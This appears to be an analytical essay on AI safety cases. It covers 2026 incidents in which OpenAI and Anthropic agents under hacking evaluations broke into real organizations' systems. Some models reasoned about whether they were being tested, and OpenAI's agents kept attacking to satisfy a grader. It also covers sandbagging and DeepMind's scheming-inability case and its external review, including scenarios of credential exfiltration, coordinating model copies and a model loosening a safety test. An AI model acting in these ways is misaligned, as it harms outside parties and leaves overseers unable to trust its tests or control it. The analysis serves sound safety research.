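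Stelling and colleagues scored only the commitments in the companies' frameworks, so a company that scored 0% may still do open-ended testing. They note that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper. But without a commitment, a regulator can't assume that the practice continues. The frameworks also contain almost nothing about adding what red teams discover to the company's analysis of how harm could occur. NVIDIA scored 10% on that criterion and the other eleven companies scored 0%, so even a successful open-ended search might not change the list.

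### When the test itself caused harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was red-teaming for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data that was not part of the test. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic and its testing partner had both believed that the models could not reach the internet.

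Someone writing a safety case for these tests would have had to consider the objection that the test itself may cause harm. The developers had clearly thought of this, since they had tried to seal off the tests to keep models from affecting anything outside. The general worry was also in print. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI's framework already tracked the risk of models undermining safeguards, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's framework of April 2026 mentioned threats to the measures that contain AI systems.

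General statements like these did not raise the specific objection that this test, with these models and these barriers, could harm outsiders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's staff therefore had the evidence for that objection more than a month before the break-in. An independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research reveals less about the missed warnings because, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13.

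Nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed a warning, but the objection was still foreseeable, because checking that a sealed test is really sealed is an ordinary precaution. Anthropic says that carefully checking for internet access before the tests, and watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. When it searched its records, it identified all three incidents by the following day, although the earliest dated from April. The search was easier because Anthropic knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for.

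Reviewers can foresee an objection in general terms even when nobody could have predicted the mechanism. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work. The developers' best defense is that few people would have predicted this. But a reviewer could have asked what would happen if an agent reached a real company's systems without predicting that the agents would cooperate.

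These incidents reveal a gap in any safety case that begins at release. Developers run hacking tests with reduced safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did in these tests, so in this respect the tests were more dangerous than the product. Such a test needs its own safety case, which can't rely on the expected result, because a developer who already knew what the model could do wouldn't need to run the test. The barriers must be strong enough to contain the most capable model the test might reveal.

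### Models that reason about the test

The same incidents provide evidence about whether models recognize tests and act differently in them. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they responded in different ways to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued the attack. In two of them, its written reasoning treated the real company as part of the exercise.
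- Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its planned action would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded, wrongly, that it was in a simulation, and went ahead.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. They still show that some current models consider whether a situation is real and that their conclusion can affect how they act.

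Believing that it was in a simulation made Mythos 5 less careful, so a test that it recognized might exaggerate the danger. People usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test and make red-team results too reassuring. But a model that mistakes a simulation for reality can also take real use for a simulation, which could hurt people after release.

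OpenAI's agents reasoned about how the test would score them. Most already had the correct answer to their task, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI says its grader did not check this and that the extra effort did not raise their scores.

The evidence for deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is thinner. Stelling and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues reporting that language models can strategically underperform on evaluations. The paper does not show that a model has done this to pass a real safety test, and OpenAI's agents were trying to score higher. Still, agents' lengthy reasoning about their grader is part of the special reason that Austin's rule requires, because a model would need the same skill to fail convincingly. That seems enough to require a check for sandbagging,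 but not enough to assume that every failure is deliberate.

One possible check for a hidden ability is to train the model to perform the task. Jones and colleagues warn that such methods may produce behavior too rare ever to occur in practice and may miss behavior that does occur. Another check is to read the model's written reasoning, which revealed much of what is known about the July incidents. This is less useful if a model can underperform without writing down that it is doing so.

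### What a red-team report must state

A report that "testers found no serious problems" leaves every premise in the argument unsupported. If its silence is to count as evidence, the report should state:

- which harms the testers looked for, what counted as success and how often the grader was wrong;
- how the developer chose the testers, what they were expert in and whom it counted as a participant;
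- how many hours they worked, how many attempts they made and when they last found something new;
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards and tools, and whether they could retrain it;
- how the test differed from real use, and whether each difference made success easier or harder;
- what the developer did to detect deliberate underperformance and recognition of the test;
- how many records of the model's behavior someone examined, and what they were looking for;
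- what harm the test could have done to outsiders, and how the developer checked its barriers.

Developers who look only at scores may overlook the item about records. Anthropic's six runs were about one in every 23,500 runs, so someone who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing none of them. A search for signs of internet access found them quickly.

The report should also give evidence of the testers' detection probability, meaning how likely they were to succeed if the model was unsafe. The developer could give them two versions of the system, one with a known weakness, without saying which is which. If they break the weakened version within 50 hours, their failure to break the other in 2,000 is some evidence that it is safe, but if they break neither, that failure is very weak evidence. Anthropic made a similar comparison with its 10,000 computer-generated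 prompts, 86% of which worked on the model without classifiers. A test like this probably overstates the testers' ability, as planting faults in a safety case does.

The claim in the safety case should be no broader than the test. For the 2026 classifiers, the developer could write that testers spent over 1,700 hours looking for a strategy that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions and did not find one. The developer would have to defend each of the premises about effort, skill, access and resemblance to real use before claiming that attackers will not find one either. A claim that the model is safe would also need an argument about the harms that nobody asked the testers to look for.

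## External review and objections that arrive after approval

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a list of objections to its own argument. A team of outsiders later looked for more objections, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports the results. Comparing the two lists shows what kinds of objection a developer can miss even when looking for them.

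### Two capabilities, at least one missing

DeepMind's case is an inability argument about *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It concerns two capabilities. *Stealth* is the ability to act without overseers noticing. *Situational awareness* is knowing facts about oneself and one's deployment, and being able to use them. The argument is:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
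2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows deductively, as Rushby's rules require. DeepMind supports the first premise by comparing the model to an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed at sabotage. The second premise rests on the model's poor results in five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

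The reviewers counted ten defeaters that DeepMind had named itself. Five concern oversight. The model might write code too advanced for people to follow, act too fast for them, or have more opportunities for harm than an employee, and companies might oversee AI less closely than staff because they trust it too much or want to save money. The other five concern the tests. The tasks for each capability may have been too hard or too specific, the model may have underperformed on either set of tasks, and the human comparison group was very small.

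DeepMind called these defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. DeepMind had therefore raised the objections without properly accepting them as residual doubts.

### What six part-time reviewers added

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Two of them checked the argument step by step and listed 20 defeaters, ten of which were new and the rest DeepMind's own.

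| New defeater | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|
| The top-level claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | Comparing the claim with the text |
| A stealthy model without situational awareness could cause harm if its prompt supplied the facts it needed | Asking whether stealth is enough by itself |
| A model without stealth could persuade employees to reduce oversight | Asking whether awareness is enough by itself |
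| The deployment could supply part of both capabilities | Drawing a diagram of the deployed system |
| Leaked credentials or excessive access could replace situational awareness | Considering ordinary human error |
| The cited papers do not show that experts agree on how much awareness a model would need | Reading the cited papers |
| DeepMind assumes that oversight works but gives no evidence | Asking what supports the premise |
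| The stealth tests mainly examine the model without its surrounding software | Comparing the tests with real use |
| The pass mark for situational awareness is arbitrary | Asking how DeepMind chose it |
| The situational awareness tests are narrow | Sorting the tests by what they measure |

All ten defeaters look foreseeable. The reviewers worked part-time from published documents, and some had never worked on a safety case. The fourth defeater is perhaps the least obvious, but it follows fairly directly from a diagram the reviewers drew. The diagram has 11 components, and DeepMind's tests examined only one of them, the language model. The ninth is hardly new, because the reviewers mention that DeepMind had acknowledged its thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary".

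That none of the ten was unconceived says nothing about how many such objections remain, since no review can list one.

The second and third defeaters would be hard to fix. If either capability is enough for severe harm, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both, as the reviewers recommend. Suppose the tests justified 90% confidence that the model lacks each capability, and the two were independent. DeepMind could then be 99% confident that the model lacks at least one, but only 81% confident that it lacks both. Showing that the model lacks both would still not address the fifth defeater, because a careless employee can give powerful credentials to a model that has neither capability.

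The reviewers illustrated this danger with the example of a safety researcher who tests an AI agent in a sandbox, using a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent copies credentials to an outside location and establishes a foothold there. The reviewers considered this moderately plausible and thought it required neither stealth nor situational awareness. They also warned that many copies of a model, each with limited permissions, might coordinate to do what none could do alone.

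Less than three months later, OpenAI's agents cooperated in their attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers were writing about Google, so they had not objected to OpenAI's tests. But the published warning makes it harder to argue that nobody could have been expected to think of cooperation between agents.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous. It can group objections that look minor when listed separately and show that they all threaten the same premise.

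The first objection is to DeepMind's reliance on tests. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully support DeepMind's claim, and that two others are weak evidence against it. They concluded that the results are moderate evidence that the model lacks the skills measured, but only weak evidence that it lacks the skills that matter in deployment.

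DeepMind could answer those criticisms with better tests, but not another objection in the counter-case. This objection is that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish such a low probability by testing a system only from the outside. If that is right, every inability argument based only on such tests fails when the possible harm is severe.

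The reviewers also complain that DeepMind offers no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging. Proof is too much to ask, but they report that DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging, which is a serious omission. A model with enough situational awareness to pass the tests might also be able to fail them deliberately, and have a reason to do so.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. AI systems may also produce more than people can realistically check. In DeepMind's own results, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

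In the third, the reviewers argue that tests of a finished model cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organization behind it. They ask whether updates could invalidate the results, whether the testing software is reliable, whether managers would resist commercial pressure and whether staff are competent. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general.

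### Two accidents as counter-examples

One premise of DeepMind's comparison with employees is that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers challenge it by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million.

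DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was not severe by that definition, which leaves CrowdStrike as the only counter-example, though one is enough to refute a claim that says "cannot".

DeepMind could narrow its claim to say that people under default oversight cannot *deliberately* cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike accident is weaker evidence against that claim, because it shows that a disastrous change can get through ordinary checks without anyone hiding it, but not that a saboteur could count on the checks failing. But a model that submits thousands of changes would have many more chances than an employee, and would not need every attempt to succeed.

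The Société Générale affair, which the reviewers mention only briefly, is a better counterexample to the narrower claim. A trader there concealed unauthorized positions that cost the bank about €4.9 billion in 2008. He deliberately evaded oversight but was not trying to harm the bank.

### Why the two lists cannot show how many objections remain

Two lists of objections to one argument seem to invite a capture-recapture estimate. DeepMind listed 10, the reviewers listed 20, and 10 appear on both lists, so the formula gives

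$$\hat{N} = \frac{10 \times 20}{10} = 20$$

The reviewers had read DeepMind's list and copied its 10 entries into their own, so the overlap was bound to be 10. The formula would therefore have implied that no defeaters remained to be found, however many new ones the reviewers had added.

Comparing the first lists of the two members who checked the argument does not help either. Each member checked a separate branch before criticizing the other's work, so those lists would have had little in common however thorough the members were.

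All six team members first read the case separately and listed their doubts, and those lists might support an estimate. Six is more than the minimum of four inspectors that Briand and colleagues recommended. But the reviewers published only a pooled summary, which does not show who raised which doubts. The summary mentions a few significant points that the team never developed, such as that the case treats scheming ability as all or nothing.

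If the reviewers published the six lists, an analyst would first have to remove DeepMind's ten defeaters, which everyone had seen. The estimate might still be too low, because the whole team had studied the same review method the week before. The reviewers report that team members with more relevant experience spotted problems more readily, so the analyst should not assume that all six were equally likely to find each problem.

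Future reviewers could avoid the copying problem if the developer withheld its list of defeaters until they had written their own. The reviewers recommend something similar for other parts of the work, such as identifying routes to harm, because people who see the developer's analysis first tend to follow it.

### A deployment standard for what may have been research

The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. The model's documentation cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

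If the case was only research, most of the third counter-case would not apply, because a research paper does not need to include a hazard log or evidence about a company's safety culture. The complaints about the overly broad claim, the unsupported premise about oversight and the repetitive tests would still be fair, because they concern whether the argument supports its conclusion. Developers can prevent this confusion by stating which decision a safety case is meant to support, as the reviewers advise.

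The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe. By Barnett and Li's test, their unfavorable verdict therefore has little weight, because reviewers given that task would probably object to any case. Readers can still check the specific faults they reported.

In October 2025 and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case call this the closest related work they know of. They had less contact with DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic, which they name as a difference. Closer contact could have saved them a lot of effort, because they worked out hazards and drew a system model that DeepMind may already have had. With a quick exchange, they could have rejected the case early because of its unclear scope and requested the missing documents.

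But reviewers who work closely with a developer may adopt its assumptions. They can reduce that risk by recording their own objections before the first meeting.

### How long an approval lasts

DeepMind limited its case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months. The review appeared about a year after the case, when that period had already ended. Even if the reviewers had started on the day DeepMind published the case, their three months of work would have left decision-makers only one month to use the findings.

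A short period makes sense because an inability argument depends on the model lacking certain capabilities, and developers are working to improve those capabilities. Situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful. Customers also want agents that can plan and understand what other people know, and stealth depends partly on both skills. The reviewers therefore ask developers to explain what would show that the safety case no longer holds.

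Some arithmetic shows how quickly confidence can decline. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month of a change that undermines a sound case. The probability that the case is still sound after *t* months is

$$0.95^t$$

This is about 81% after four months and 54% after a year. A developer that wanted to keep it above 90% would have to renew the case every two months. The 5% is invented, and a real developer would have to estimate the rate from how often past changes invalidated its arguments.

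The reviewers also recommend triggers for reopening a case, including model updates, jumps in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats. They want the developer to monitor the system for strange behavior and near misses, and to revise the list of hazards based on the findings.

Developers need both triggers and expiry dates. A trigger can reopen a case the day a relevant change occurs, but only if somebody expected that kind of change. An expiry date forces another search even if nobody has noticed a problem, so it offers some protection against objections no one had thought of when the case was approved.

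Neither helps much if a model has damaged the process for assessing its successors. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a misaligned model that helps maintain a company's software slightly loosens the scoring of a safety test. Months later, a more dangerous model passes that test. The new model's safety case may look sound and up to date, but the developer would also need to check who or what wrote the test.

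### Responding to a late objection

When someone raises an objection after approval, the developer should ask whether it was already valid at the time of approval. An objection based on an attack technique that became possible only later is no reason to think worse of the original review. But if the reviewers missed a fault that was there all along, they may have missed others, so fixing that one fault isn't enough.

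Suppose assessors had thought it equally likely that their review would catch 90% of sound objections or only 50%, and a sound objection then arrives after approval. The weaker review is five times as likely to have missed it (50% against 10%), so the probability that the review was the weaker kind rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The assessors' estimate of the chance that their review catches any given sound objection falls from 70% to about 57%. The developer should then repeat some of the search, including in parts of the case that the new objection does not affect.

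OpenAI faced late objections during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company saw failures its existing evaluations had not captured, and paused access. OpenAI then built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring that covers whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

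This order was sensible because investigation takes time and the model could have done damage meanwhile. But the new evaluations were based on failures that had already happened, so passing them is only weak evidence about failures nobody has seen.

A developer can decide whether to pause by comparing the risk with what users would lose. Let *p* be the probability that the objection is sound, *H* the expected harm per day if it is, and *B* the benefit per day that a pause would forgo. Pausing is worthwhile if

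$$p \times H > B$$

Suppose an objection has a 5% chance of being sound, a sound one would mean $50 million of expected harm per day, and a pause would cost $1 million per day. The expected harm from not pausing is then $2.5 million per day, so the developer should pause. The length of the investigation does not affect this decision as long as the daily figures stay the same, because it multiplies the harm and the cost equally.

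An unspecified objection normally gives no reason to pause, because the assessors should already have allowed for it when they approved the system.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer to gather evidence from smaller runs. The longer hold is closer to withdrawing an approval, because further work had to wait for new evidence.

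### When other cases depend on the one in doubt

A late objection can spread to other companies' safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* uses DeepMind's case as a possible component of a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company, and also draws on the external review. During the exercise, RobotCorp's case drops the premise about oversight that it had inherited.

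Real customers would find this difficult because, according to the study, frontier developers do not currently provide component safety cases. A customer that cannot see its supplier's argument cannot tell which of its own claims a new objection affects. Suppliers could keep a list of the customers that rely on each case and notify them when reopening it.

The study also identifies two timing problems with RobotCorp's promise to take its coding agent offline: the delay between detection and response, and the growth of capabilities while the promise is in force. Some of the agent's code is already in shipped robots, so withdrawing the agent also requires a plan to recall or repair them.

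The study also has the decision-maker keep a register of things she does not understand and note whether each one matters. An entry can stay open after approval. If she had recorded that she did not know how quickly the supplier could disable the agent, and someone later reported a slow shutdown, she could go straight to the claims that depend on speed.

### Safety cases before training ends

A developer may also have to stop while it is still building a model. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety cases for training includes live monitoring that alerts someone on call and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of agents' behavior, which would help investigators work out whether a late objection had been sound from the start.

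In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the proposal, whose operational guidelines include dissents in the form of pre-mortems, the ability to roll a model back, and a check on the completeness of residual risks. The pre-mortems are the clearest provision for finding unraised objections. Their value will depend on who takes part, since people who want a run to continue may not look hard for reasons to stop it. Mowshowitz lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, and he would like to add board members and technical staff.

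Mowshowitz worries about the proposal's reliance on listing risks, and such lists tend to look complete even when they are not. He would also treat an attempt at misaligned behavior as an incident even if it was blocked. That would be a useful trigger for reopening a safety case, because a blocked attempt can refute a claim about the model's intentions without causing any damage.

According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, so it is unclear how far they would apply to a hacking evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The safety reviews in OpenAI's November 2026 account do cover both kinds of deployment. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies belong to OpenAI or its foundation, so neither replaces an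 outside review.

### What current rules ask of reviewers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. It covers publicly released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight, the kind of risk that DeepMind's case addresses.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under the EU rules to reassess, at least every six months, whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. These are triggers for reopening a case, but the six-month interval is longer than the four months DeepMind gave its own argument. OpenAI also uses independent evaluators to test its safeguards,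 but they red-team the model rather than review the case.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a search for unraised objections. Developers that sign it agree to run open-ended tests intended to reveal unexpected behavior. But these tests are designed to find faults in the model, and they would not reveal an overly broad claim or an unsupported premise about oversight in the safety case.

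Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 could bring more outsiders into the process. How many unraised objections they find will depend on what they have to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework may catch a missed deadline but has no reason to look for a hazard the framework leaves out.
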